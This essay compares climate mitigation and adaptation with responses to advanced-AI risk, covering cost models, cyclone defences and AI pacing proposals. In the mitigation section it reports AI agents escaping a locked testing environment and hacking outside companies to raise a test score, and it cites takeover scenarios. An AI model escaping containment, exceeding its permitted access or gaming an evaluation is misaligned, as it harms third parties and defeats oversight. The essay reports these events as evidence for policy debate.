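# Mitigation and adaptation as responses to climate change and to advanced AI

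## What mitigation and adaptation mean for climate and for AI

In climate policy, mitigation reduces the greenhouse gases that warm the planet, and adaptation reduces the harm that the warming does. Some AI governance researchers apply the same distinction to the risks from advanced AI, meaning systems that approach or exceed human abilities. For them, mitigation means changing which systems companies build and who gets to use them, and adaptation means changing other parts of society so that the same systems do less damage.

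### Two responses to a rising sea

The standard definitions come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC's *Glossary* for its Sixth Assessment Report defines mitigation as "a human intervention to reduce emissions or enhance the sinks of greenhouse gases". A sink is anything that removes these gases from the air, such as a growing forest. In human societies, adaptation means adjusting to the actual or expected climate and its effects, in order to limit harm or make use of any benefits.

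A low-lying coastal town is mitigating climate change when it replaces the gas boilers in its schools, runs its buses on clean electricity or plants trees on the hills behind it. These measures will not keep the sea out of the high street, because the town's emissions are a tiny share of the world's. The town is adapting when it builds a seawall, stops developers from building houses on land that floods, or helps families move uphill.

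Scientific American's *Adapt or Mitigate?* recommends adaptation measures, and one of its examples is also mitigation. The Indonesian city of Surabaya restored mangrove forests, which absorb floodwater, weaken storm surges and take carbon out of the air. Other measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, are neither mitigation nor adaptation. Reflecting sunlight would cool the planet without reducing greenhouse gases, so the IPCC treats it separately from mitigation.

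The town also has to choose whether to raise the wall before or after the first serious flood. The IPCC's 2001 *Glossary of Terms* calls the first option anticipatory adaptation and the second reactive adaptation. Waiting has some advantages, since after a flood the town knows where the water comes in and people are more willing to pay for a wall. But waiting only works if the town survives the flood, as most towns do in most floods. It is much less obvious that a society could still react after every harm from AI.

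These responses draw on a society's resilience, which is its ability to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi et al., 2025) notes that resilience can mean coping, which preserves a system much as it was, or transformation, which changes it, and that the two can conflict. For example, a town that rebuilds the same street after every flood is coping, while one that moves uphill is transforming, giving up part of what it was in order to be safer.

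### How adaptation stopped looking like surrender

For a long time, many campaigners for emission cuts did not want to hear about adaptation measures such as seawalls. In 1992 Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, dismissed adaptation as lazy, "an arrogant faith in our ability to react in time to save our skins". His remark reflected a fear among activists that industries and governments would treat any talk of adjusting to warming as an excuse to go on causing it.

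*History and Politics of Climate Change Adaptation* (Singh and Bose, 2018) argues that rich countries had their own, financial reason to avoid discussing adaptation. The paper advocates for developing countries, but the treaty text supports its main point. The UN climate convention of 1992 obliged developed countries to help vulnerable poorer ones with the costs of adapting, so discussing adaptation came close to accepting responsibility for the warming. Diplomats spent the next few years on the Kyoto Protocol, which dealt with emissions, and adaptation came up mostly as a side issue in talks on technology or training.

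*Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (Pielke, Prins, Rayner and colleagues, 2007), published in *Nature*, is the best-known criticism of this silence about adaptation. It gave three reasons why the silence could not last. First, emission cuts would take decades to noticeably affect the climate, and past emissions had already made some warming unavoidable. Second, societies were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to greenhouse gases, such as rapid population growth along coasts. Third, the countries that stood to suffer most were by then demanding help to adapt.

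The commentary's deeper objection, which also bears on AI, was that climate diplomacy treated adaptation as something nobody would need if emissions fell fast enough. Pielke and colleagues thought this was backwards, because most climate harms added to losses that were already huge. Protecting people from floods, for example, is worthwhile whatever causes the floods. In the Philippines, policymakers had begun to acknowledge the flood threat from a sea-level rise of one to three millimetres a year, but they overlooked or ignored groundwater pumping, which was lowering the land by several centimetres a year and in places by more than ten.

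Official views changed quickly after that. At Bali in 2007 governments made adaptation a separate pillar of the negotiations, and at Cancún in 2010 they gave it the same priority as mitigation. Gore changed his mind too, telling *The Economist* in 2008, "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention." Pielke (2008) welcomed the remark in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*.

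Developing countries still had to fight for adaptation to be treated equally with mitigation. According to Singh and Bose, developed countries entered the 2015 Paris talks wanting national pledges to cover only emissions, and developing countries opposed this. Article 7 of the *Paris Agreement* (2015) set a global goal of building the capacity to adapt, strengthening resilience and reducing vulnerability. In the same article, the parties recognised that more mitigation can reduce the need for further adaptation. Mitigation and adaptation had become parts of one policy, each affecting how much of the other a country needs.

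### The same division applied to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves, Heim and Anderljung, 2024) is the fullest attempt to apply the distinction between mitigation and adaptation to AI, and it explicitly draws the parallel with climate change. The paper's counterpart to mitigation is "capability-modifying" intervention, which means changing which AI capabilities exist and how they spread. Adaptation means adjusting other aspects of society to reduce the expected harm, "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse".

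The phrase "holding fixed" gives a way to tell adaptation from mitigation. A measure is adaptation if it would still reduce the harm with the same AI systems in existence and the same people having access to them, and mitigation if it works by changing the systems or who has access.

To show where each kind of measure acts, Bernardi and colleagues break the path from an AI system to its harmful effects into five steps. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a chosen person a deceptive message to get into an organisation's computers. General-purpose AI models can write such messages automatically.

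| Step | What happens in the phishing case | What can act just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can write convincing personal messages | Mitigation: leave the capability out, or train the model to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available to many users, criminals among them | Mitigation: release it in stages, or cut off customers who break the rules |
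| Use | A criminal has the model write to the staff of an arms manufacturer | Adaptation by avoidance |
| Initial harm | An employee falls for a message, and the criminal gets at secret files | Adaptation by defence |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weak points, and people die as a result | Adaptation by remedy |

Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer could make its staff's names and contact details hard to find, so that the criminal has fewer people to write to. Governments can also threaten punishment. A prison sentence comes after the crime, but it counts as avoidance because the prospect of prison can deter someone who has not yet acted.

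If the messages are sent anyway, defence lowers the chance that one of them succeeds. The company can install software that flags suspicious mail and train its staff to recognise phishing. It can also restrict its most sensitive files to a few people and require a colleague's approval each time one of them opens a file, so that fooling one employee is not enough to gain access.

Remedy applies once a theft has succeeded. The company could keep false and misleading documents on its servers alongside the real ones. Governments could make it less rewarding for engineers who know the weapon to work for the buyer, since written plans are often of little use without people's unwritten knowledge. For an ordinary financial scam, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an explainer by one of the paper's authors, suggests better spam filters as defence and insurance or compensation for victims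 as remedy.

The false documents are a remedy, but they only help a company that planted them before the theft. A compensation scheme is also a remedy, and it can start a year after the scam. A measure's place in the chain therefore does little to determine when it has to be built, and the choice between anticipatory and reactive adaptation comes up separately at every step.

The boundaries between the steps are also partly a matter of choice, as Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge. If the initial harm occurs when an employee types a password into a fake page, rather than when the criminal reaches the files, then the rule about a colleague's approval counts as remedy instead of defence. The choice matters little as long as an analyst picks one event and uses it consistently.

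Nearly all the adaptation measures in the phishing case would be worth taking even if humans still wrote every fraudulent message, just as in the argument about Philippine floods. When AI enlarges an existing problem, such as fraud, adaptation can build on what banks, police forces and IT departments already do, and the money is not wasted if the AI threat turns out smaller than people feared. Adaptation has no such existing work to build on when AI creates a problem with no real precedent.

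Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a continuing cycle in which society identifies a risk, looks for responses, carries some of them out and checks whether they worked. They use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep this cycle going. The precedents they cite differ in speed. Road safety campaigns and speed limits helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain, but societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

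They also foresaw the objection that Gore once made. Their main worry about the paper was that readers would take it as a call to do less about the AI systems themselves, and they warn that adaptation should not free developers to take risks. It is harder to say whether AI safety has its own adaptation taboo. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay, a writer who has spent a career on climate wonders whether work on making AI systems safe overshadows other responses. The suspicion is reasonable, but it rests only on one newcomer's impressions.

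The parallel between climate and AI is loose in at least two ways. First, climate mitigation includes sinks, which remove emitted carbon dioxide from the air, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, nobody can recall the copies. Second, a coastal engineer can design a wall for a particular rise in sea level, but AI adaptation has no comparable single quantity to plan for. Capabilities spread at different rates and cause different harms, often by routes that Bernardi and colleagues judge far more indirect and unpredictable than those of climate change.

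### Sorting the doubtful cases

Writers on AI often call any reduction of risk "mitigation", as risk managers and security engineers do. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* counted at least 12 companies with published safety frameworks and said that these set out "risk mitigation measures". Even the explainer on AI adaptation describes adapting "to mitigate" harms. In that broad sense a spam filter is a mitigation, and the word no longer distinguishes mitigation from adaptation. In the narrower climate sense, mitigation acts at the source, by changing which AI systems exist, how safe they are and who can use them.

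The meaning of "resilience" also tends to broaden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to measures as different as media literacy programmes and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) warns that it could become "an empty buzzword".

Even with these definitions, several important measures are hard to classify. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Because it changes the systems, it is mitigation by the "holding fixed" test. Yet Bernardi and colleagues, in an example about people handing decisions over to AI, include under the heading of defence the effort to ensure that systems act as people wish even where nobody can supervise them effectively. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, since making a system trustworthy changes the system. The Singapore AI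 Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of international research priorities, has separate chapters on developing trustworthy systems, control and societal resilience.

The distinction between mitigation and adaptation is also unclear for older technologies. Bernardi and colleagues mention the airbag as an invention that helped society adapt to cars, although an airbag is part of the car.

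Whether human sign-off on an AI system's decisions counts as mitigation or adaptation depends on who imposes it. A hospital that requires a doctor to approve every treatment an AI system proposes is adapting, because it changes its own procedures and not the system. A law to keep nuclear launches under human control, like the one US senators proposed in 2023, is also adaptation. If the developer builds the system so that it cannot act without approval, the same safeguard is mitigation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this kind of human oversight as resilience and does not separate mitigation from adaptation.

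Staged release, in which a company widens access to a model step by step, is mitigation by the test because it changes who has the capability and when. Its purpose can still be to help society adapt. Bernardi and colleagues recommend it because it gives society more time to prepare, much as slower sea-level rise would give the town more time to finish its wall.

Defensive AI is perhaps the hardest case to classify. An AI system that finds and repairs security flaws in a hospital's software protects the hospital, but building it can also add to the risk, because a system that can find flaws to repair can usually find flaws to exploit. The closest climate comparison is an air conditioner that runs on coal power, which protects the people in the room but adds to global warming. The IPCC uses the term "maladaptation" for adjustments that raise the risk, including through extra emissions. Defensive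 AI need not raise the risk if defenders get the capability well before attackers do. Using the system is adaptation, while decisions about building it and who gets it first belong to mitigation.

Identifying where a measure acts in the chain does not show that it works. Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about the merits of the interventions they list, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested. It is therefore unclear whether adaptation can be a second major response to AI, as it is to climate change, and for which harms. Some people who think about AI risk would put mitigation first. Others doubt that mitigation can hold and would build up resilience, and still others think delay is useful mainly because it gives society time to adapt. They disagree in part about how fast dangerous capabilities spread and how fast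 institutions can respond. They also disagree about which harms matter most, which may be harder to resolve because harms differ in whether they can be remedied. A bank can refund a customer after a fraud, but human extinction would leave nobody to carry out a remedy.

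## Why climate policy needs both, and where adaptation stops working

Economists treat mitigation and adaptation as parts of one problem with three costs: spending on cutting emissions, spending on adapting, and the damage that still happens. The best policy has the lowest total cost. It usually leaves some damage, because preventing the last bit of harm costs more than bearing it.

### Finding the cheapest mix

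An invented example shows how the two interact. Let m be the share of future warming that a society prevents, and a the share of the remaining damage that it avoids by adapting, both between 0 and 1. The total cost, in arbitrary units, is

100(1 − m)²(1 − a) + 60m² + 80a²

The first term is the damage, which is 100 if nobody does anything. The square reflects the common assumption that damage grows faster than temperature, so preventing half the warming removes three-quarters of the damage. The other two terms are the costs of mitigation and adaptation, which also rise with the square because a sensible society takes the cheap measures first.

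| Policy | m | a | Remaining damage | Spending on mitigation | Spending on adaptation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Adaptation alone | 0 | 0.625 | 37.5 | 0 | 31.25 | 68.75 |
| Mitigation alone | 0.625 | 0 | 14.1 | 23.4 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Best mix | 0.6 | 0.1 | 14.4 | 21.6 | 0.8 | 36.8 |

Mitigation alone does far better here than adaptation alone, and adding adaptation to it saves only another 0.7. But that ranking depends on the invented prices. If mitigation cost four times as much, the total with mitigation alone would be 70.6, and adaptation alone would do better.

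The effect of each on the other depends less on the prices. The marginal benefit of adaptation is 100(1 − m)² and its marginal cost is 160a. The best amount of adaptation is where the two are equal, at a = 0.625(1 − m)², so the more a society mitigates, the less adaptation is worth buying. The same reasoning gives the best amount of mitigation as m = (1 − a)/(1.6 − a), which falls from 0.625 with no adaptation to about 0.45 when adaptation removes half the damage.

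Economists therefore call the two "substitutes", though not in the everyday sense that a society could pick just one. In this formula, the first small step of adaptation costs almost nothing, so some adaptation is worthwhile as long as any damage remains.

Adaptation is also worth much more when mitigation falls short. If governments prevent only a fifth of the warming, the best level of adaptation is 0.4, which lowers the total from 66.4 to 53.6, a saving of 12.8. At m = 0.6, the best level of adaptation saves only 0.8. A society that doubts whether the world will cut emissions has good reason to prepare for more warming than the best mix would leave, even if it thinks prevention is the better policy.

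The example also assumes that one planner chooses both numbers. *Knowledge for a warmer world* (2021), an analysis of patents for adaptation technologies, points out that in practice different people choose them. The benefits of adaptation are mostly local and often private, while mitigation contributes to a global public good, which reaches everyone whether or not they helped provide it. A town keeps the benefit of a wall it builds but shares the benefit of its emission cuts with the whole world. Towns acting on their own will therefore mitigate too little and then need more adaptation than a world planner would have chosen.

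### What the climate-economy models find

Researchers have put this trade-off into integrated assessment models, which link the world economy to the climate. One of the best known, William Nordhaus's DICE, originally included adaptation only implicitly, as part of its estimate of damage. *AD-DICE* (de Bruin, Dellink and Tol, 2009) made adaptation a separate choice. As in the invented example, adaptation removes a fraction of the damage, at a cost that rises more and more steeply.

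De Bruin and colleagues fitted a cost curve for adaptation to published estimates, and it rises steeply. Avoiding 15% of the damage costs about 0.01% of world output and avoiding a third costs about 0.2%, but avoiding all of it would cost 11.5%. Under the best policy, adaptation removes 33% of the damage on average and never more than 45%.

In AD-DICE, adaptation alone gives higher welfare than mitigation alone, the reverse of the ranking in the invented example. This is largely because emission cuts take decades to slow the warming, so adaptation accounts for most of the reduction in damage until about 2100, and mitigation for most of it afterwards. The ranking therefore depends on the weight given to people in the distant future. A higher discount rate gives them less weight and shifts the best policy towards adaptation. De Bruin and colleagues also point out that short-sighted governments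 would tend to spend too much on adaptation and too little on mitigation, because the benefits of adaptation arrive sooner.

The model assumes that every adaptation measure brings its benefits within the same decade, which fits air conditioning better than seawalls. It also leaves out uncertainty and irreversible change. Irreversibility is usually an argument for prevention, but de Bruin and colleagues note that it can also favor adaptation, which may be the only policy left once an ice sheet has begun to collapse.

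More adaptation is not always better, either. *How Harmful are Adaptation Restrictions* (de Bruin and Dellink, 2009), a follow-up, drops the assumption that societies adapt by the right amount. It finds that substantial over-investment in adaptation can be very harmful, because the cost of each further step rises sharply.

Models give different results on whether adaptation should slow emission cuts. *Adaptation can help mitigation* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2013) models countries cooperating to keep greenhouse gases below a fixed concentration. In the cheapest plan, countries cut emissions early and spent heavily on adaptation a few decades later. Adaptation lowered the total cost of the policy but did not justify delaying the cuts. This result is partly due to the fixed target, which leaves little room for adaptation to replace emission cuts.

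*AD-MERGE 2.0* (Amirmoeini, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) models how emissions respond to adaptation. Under roughly current policies, adding the best possible adaptation delayed emission cuts by nearly two decades and raised warming in 2100 from 2.3°C to 2.4°C. People were still much better off with adaptation. Damage and adaptation spending together came to about 10% of world GDP in 2100 with no climate policy, 5–6% with mitigation alone and under 2% with both mitigation and adaptation.

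These figures probably overstate how well adaptation works. In the model, planners have perfect foresight and face no political obstacles, and the damage estimates leave out agriculture and extreme weather. Amirmoeini and colleagues warn against reading the result as a reason to postpone mitigation. Even in the most favourable case, Africa and India still lose more than 3% of GDP to the remaining damage.

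### Two coasts that became safer

The models assume that societies can adapt well. Bangladesh is the best-known evidence that even a poor society can. In November 1970 a cyclone drove the sea over the low coast of what was then East Pakistan, killing about 300,000 people by the government's count and as many as 500,000 by other estimates. *Bay of Bengal's October cyclones grow 'less frequent, more intense'* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives official death tolls of more than 138,000 for a cyclone in 1991, 3,363 for Cyclone Sidr in 2007, and 190 for Aila in 2009. *The world has become more resilient to disasters* (Our World in Data, 2024) puts Amphan's death toll in Bangladesh in 2020 at 26.

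Most of the measures behind this fall are simple. Radar and satellites detect the storm, and volunteers carry the warning from house to house, because many coastal families have had no radio or television. People then move to raised concrete buildings, many of which serve as schools the rest of the year. According to the disaster-relief charity RedR UK, Bangladesh had 42 cyclone shelters in 1970 and more than 12,000 by 2021. The country also built embankments and replanted mangroves.

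Haque, Hashizume and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, found no scientific evidence on the precise effect of shelters, embankments or awareness campaigns, although they believed that these had saved a great many lives. Their most telling comparison is perhaps with neighbouring Myanmar, where Cyclone Nargis left more than 140,000 people dead or presumed dead in May 2008, six months after Sidr struck Bangladesh. International forecasters had given several days' warning, but little of it reached the people in danger, and there was no published information about shelters they could use.

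Luck has helped Bangladesh too. Md. Tariqul Islam, a geographer at Bishop Grosseteste University, told BGU that every severe cyclone between 1991 and Amphan had come ashore either in the Sundarbans, a mangrove forest that weakens storms, or farther west in India. A direct hit on the central or eastern coast would kill more people. Amphan and Mocha (2023) both reached the top category of strength while still at sea, and Mocha came ashore in Myanmar. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* (Alam 2026) counts only one category-4 landfall in Bangladesh since 1991, Sidr.

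Many people also still stay at home. Alam interviewed 362 older heads of household who had lived through several cyclones, and describes staying away from shelters as still a dominant response. Haque and colleagues list some of the reasons, including earlier false alarms, fear of losing property and the poor state of some shelters. The fall in the death toll is far too large to be all luck, but the system has not yet faced another storm like the one in 1991.

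A low death toll can also hide heavy losses. Preparedness has saved lives but not livelihoods (ICCCAD, *50 years of cyclone preparedness success in saving lives but not livelihood*). After Cyclone Amphan damaged the embankment in the village of Gazipara, the tide flooded homes there twice a day. Protection against one hazard also doesn't carry over to others. The cyclone system depends on warning, but lightning and landslides can strike with little warning. *Lightning, landslides and extreme rainfall test Bangladesh's disaster preparedness* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that rain, landslides and floods killed at least 44 people in July 2026, and that lightning killed 14 on a single day in April.

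The Netherlands chose a more expensive approach. On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke through dikes in the south-west and killed 1,836 people. Engineers had already warned that the dikes were too low. Within weeks the government appointed a commission, whose plan became the Delta Works, a system of dams, dikes and movable barriers that took more than four decades to finish. No sea flood has caused a comparable disaster there since. When the rivers rose dangerously in 1995, the authorities evacuated about 250,000 people, and the main dikes held.

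The commission also had to decide how much flood protection was enough. The mathematician David van Dantzig looked for the dike height that minimised the cost of building plus the expected losses from future floods, which is the adaptation half of the problem above. For the most heavily populated stretch of coast, the commission chose defences that could withstand a storm tide with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. It could estimate that chance only because there were long records of the sea's height. The Dutch must keep raising their defences as the sea rises, and strong dikes can encourage more building behind them.

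Both countries did most of this work after catastrophic floods. They could do so because the floods left most of the population alive and the state still able to build, and because people knew that the same kind of storm would come back.

### Where adaptation runs out

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report defines a "limit to adaptation" as the point at which adjusting can no longer protect what people value from intolerable risk. The limit is soft if ways to adjust may exist but are out of reach for now, usually for lack of money or working institutions, and hard if no way to adjust remains.

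Soft limits are already common. According to the report, those who have reached them include households on low-lying coasts in Australasia and on small islands, and smallholder farmers in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America. A farmer who can't afford irrigation, for example, has reached a soft limit that a loan could move. The report finds that some ecosystems, including some warm-water coral reefs, have already reached hard limits. It also finds that above 1.5°C of warming, freshwater shortages could become a hard limit for people on small islands and in regions that depend on melting snow and ice.

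Suppose a hard limit means that adaptation cannot prevent half of the 100 units of damage in the invented example. The cost of relying on adaptation alone then rises from 68.75 to about 92, while mitigation alone still costs 37.5. The case for preventing a harm at its source therefore depends partly on how much of that harm adaptation cannot prevent.

The human body sets one of the clearest limits to adaptation. In *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (2010), Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber used the wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a ventilated thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, which measures how far evaporation can cool something. Human skin stays at about 35°C, so once the wet-bulb temperature passes 35°C, sweating can no longer remove the body's heat. Even a healthy person resting in the shade with plenty of water would die after some hours. Sherwood and Huber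 calculated that such conditions would begin to appear with about 7°C of global warming and would spread to the places where most people now live at 11–12°C.

That threshold was a theoretical upper bound, and later work suggests the danger begins well below it. In 2022 Daniel Vecellio and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University reported an experiment in which 24 healthy young adults did light activity in a heated chamber. The researchers raised the heat or humidity in steps until each person's core temperature began to climb without levelling off. This happened at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C in humid conditions and 25–28°C in hot, dry air.

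The experiment doesn't show that 31°C is the limit of survival, because it measured when people lose control of their temperature during light activity, not when they would die within hours at rest. But the volunteers were young and fit, and older people are likely to struggle at lower temperatures. Extreme humid heat has also arrived earlier than the 7°C figure might suggest. In 2020 Colin Raymond and colleagues reported that weather stations in Pakistan and on the Persian Gulf had already recorded wet-bulb temperatures above 35°C, though only for an hour or two at a time.

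Air conditioning lets people live through heat that their bodies could not otherwise tolerate. The limit to adaptation is soft for a household with reliable power, but close to hard for a farm worker outdoors. A power cut on the hottest day of the year can put the household in the farm worker's position.

On low coral islands, the limit of adaptation depends on what people are trying to save. Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 11,000 people, lies mostly within a few metres of sea level. It has reclaimed land in its capital and raised it above the projected sea level, which gives residents more time. It has also prepared for people to leave through the Falepili Union treaty, which took effect in 2024 and gives up to 280 Tuvaluans a year the right to live permanently in Australia. Applications for the first ballot, in 2025, covered 8,750 people including family members, which is most of the population.

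At 280 people a year, moving everyone would take about 40 years. Moving could keep all Tuvaluans alive, but it would mean that adaptation had failed to preserve a country where people live on their own land. The treaty is meant to preserve something in between, since Australia agrees to recognise Tuvalu as a state whatever happens to its land. In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before making security deals with other countries. Peter Sutoris, an anthropologist, wrote in Undark in 2025 that adapting in the Marshall Islands means losing an ancestral homeland.

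The difference between surviving and keeping what one values also matters for AI, because people could be safe and well provided for but no longer control their future.

### Whether talk of adaptation weakens support for emission cuts

Campaigners have long worried that the option of adapting will lead voters and governments to cut mitigation far more than they should. *Power Couple?* (2026), a paper on AI and energy investment, calls this "adaptation moral hazard". Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when something shields you from the consequences. Some reduction in mitigation is justified, since even a perfect planner in the invented example does slightly less of it once adaptation is available.

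Experiments on the public provide little evidence that learning about adaptation weakens support for mitigation. In a 2016 study by Rachel Howell and colleagues, 800 people in Britain read a text about either adaptation or mitigation. On average, the topic made no difference to their attitudes towards mitigation, though reactions varied with their prior views on climate change. Amanda Carrico and colleagues also found no sign of reduced support in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (2015). In a 2014 study from New Zealand, people who considered how their own area might adapt became more willing to mitigate. One plausible explanation is that planning local measures, such as a seawall, makes the threat feel real.

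These studies measured what people said after reading a short text, so they can't rule out a slower effect over years of political debate. They also don't test how governments allocate their budgets, which is where the crowding-out in AD-MERGE 2.0 would occur. The world still spends many times more on mitigation than on adaptation. Sutoris believes rich countries have moved from preventing climate change to managing it, but his essay offers little evidence of a shift in effort.

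The blogger climateer, in *Is An Ounce of Mitigation Worth a Pound of Adaptation?*, accepts that the world needs both but works only on mitigation, arguing that it is more neglected. Adaptation brings local benefits fairly soon, so the people who benefit have a reason to do it anyway, whereas mitigation helps strangers decades later. That seems right for a rich city planning a seawall, but much less so for a poor country that can't pay for one.

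Adaptation can also raise emissions directly. *Power Couple?* considers a world in which AI helps societies adapt, so worsening climate damage increases demand for computing. Emissions then rise too, unless the extra electricity is carbon-free.

The argument became very public in October 2025, when Bill Gates published the memo *Three Tough Truths About Climate* shortly before the UN climate summit. Gates wrote that climate change is a serious problem but will not end civilisation, that temperature is not the best measure of progress, and that health and prosperity are the best defence against a warmer climate. He cited a University of Chicago estimate that projected deaths from climate change fall by more than half when researchers account for expected economic growth in poor countries. He still wanted the world to reach net-zero emissions and called for more investment in cheap clean technology.

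The climate scientist Michael Mann replied that Gates had things backwards, because warming is one of the greatest threats to poor countries' development. President Trump said that Gates had admitted he was wrong and that the "climate change hoax" was beaten. Gates called that a gigantic misreading.

The cost-minimising model supports Gates on temperature, because it minimises harm to people rather than degrees of warming. It gives less support to moving money away from emission cuts, because the benefits of those cuts arrive mostly after 2100 and a comparison of lives saved in the next few decades leaves them out. Gates was writing partly about limited aid budgets, where a vaccine may well do more good than a solar farm. His critics were mostly thinking about the world's total effort, where neither has to come at the other's expense. Trump's response put adaptation to the kind of use activists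 had always feared, and it did not require a change in public opinion.

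## The case for putting mitigation first

Bangladesh and the Netherlands built their defences after disasters that most of their people survived. Some people who work on AI risk doubt that societies would have the same chance to recover from an AI disaster and prepare better for the next one. They would put most of the effort into controlling who can get AI systems, or into slowing or stopping their development.

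### Why act at the source

Few organisations can build a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that building one takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. A government that wants to change frontier AI can therefore deal with a small number of chipmakers and developers, whereas protecting everyone from phishing requires changes at every organisation that receives email. This opportunity may not last, because a capability gets cheaper to copy once somebody has achieved it.

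Some harms could also arrive faster than people can respond. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment. The agents had then hacked at least two outside companies, which nobody had asked them to attack, to raise their score on a security test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the rival developer Anthropic, treats this as a warning. The damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, though this is one executive's forecast.

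Adaptation also relies on people being able to learn from a failure and try again. Scher and colleagues think humanity "can probably survive" AI-caused mass unemployment, wars and attacks, even on an unprecedented scale. But they think AI systems capable of permanently disempowering humanity would plausibly lead to extinction, which would leave no chance to try again.

A final argument is that, in fairness, those who create a risk should pay to reduce it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a developer should be liable for the harm it does by not taking reasonable care, though Amodei doesn't think liability is enough by itself. A company cannot pay for damage worth more than everything it owns. Rules that make a developer test a model or hold it back put some of the cost on the developer before any harm occurs.

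These arguments cover different harms, so advocates of mitigation disagree about how much to restrict. The argument about fairness applies to an ordinary scam as much as to an AI takeover, but the argument about second attempts does not apply to scams.

### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

The least restrictive approach is nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI capabilities from people who would misuse them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose it mainly to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

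Their plan starts with chips, which they compare to uranium. Governments would monitor shipments, track inventories and use chips that can report their location, to stop smugglers from supplying groups that want to train or run their own models. Developers would guard their models' weights, the trained parameters, because anyone who steals them gets the model without paying to train it. They would also add safeguards that detect and prevent malicious use, much as DNA synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens. Open-weight models are the obvious gap in this plan, since anyone can already download their weights.

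Nonproliferation would not prevent the United States or China from building superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly everything. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between rival states. Each state would threaten to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect little from voluntary pauses by companies. Their strategy also includes some adaptation, because they want governments to soften the disruption from automation.

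### Slowing the companies at the frontier

Amodei's proposals are aimed mainly at the danger that companies will lose control of the AI they build, but also at misuse. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines US legislation that would require frontier developers to assess a new model's risks when they start training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block the model's release, or even its training.

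The most unusual proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then do the same. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. Older models could continue that research in the meantime. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait, during which the new model can still work on safety and security.

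Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about these dangers. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

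The proposed wait would gain much less time than that. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

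Anthropic's voluntary steps are smaller still. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days and has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept in place throughout, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues meanwhile.

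### Stopping before superintelligence

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be suggesting a slowdown to 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after the 14-day announcement. He thinks the only safe course is to stop the car.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for stopping in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their central claim, quoted in The Decoder, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty to show what a halt would involve.

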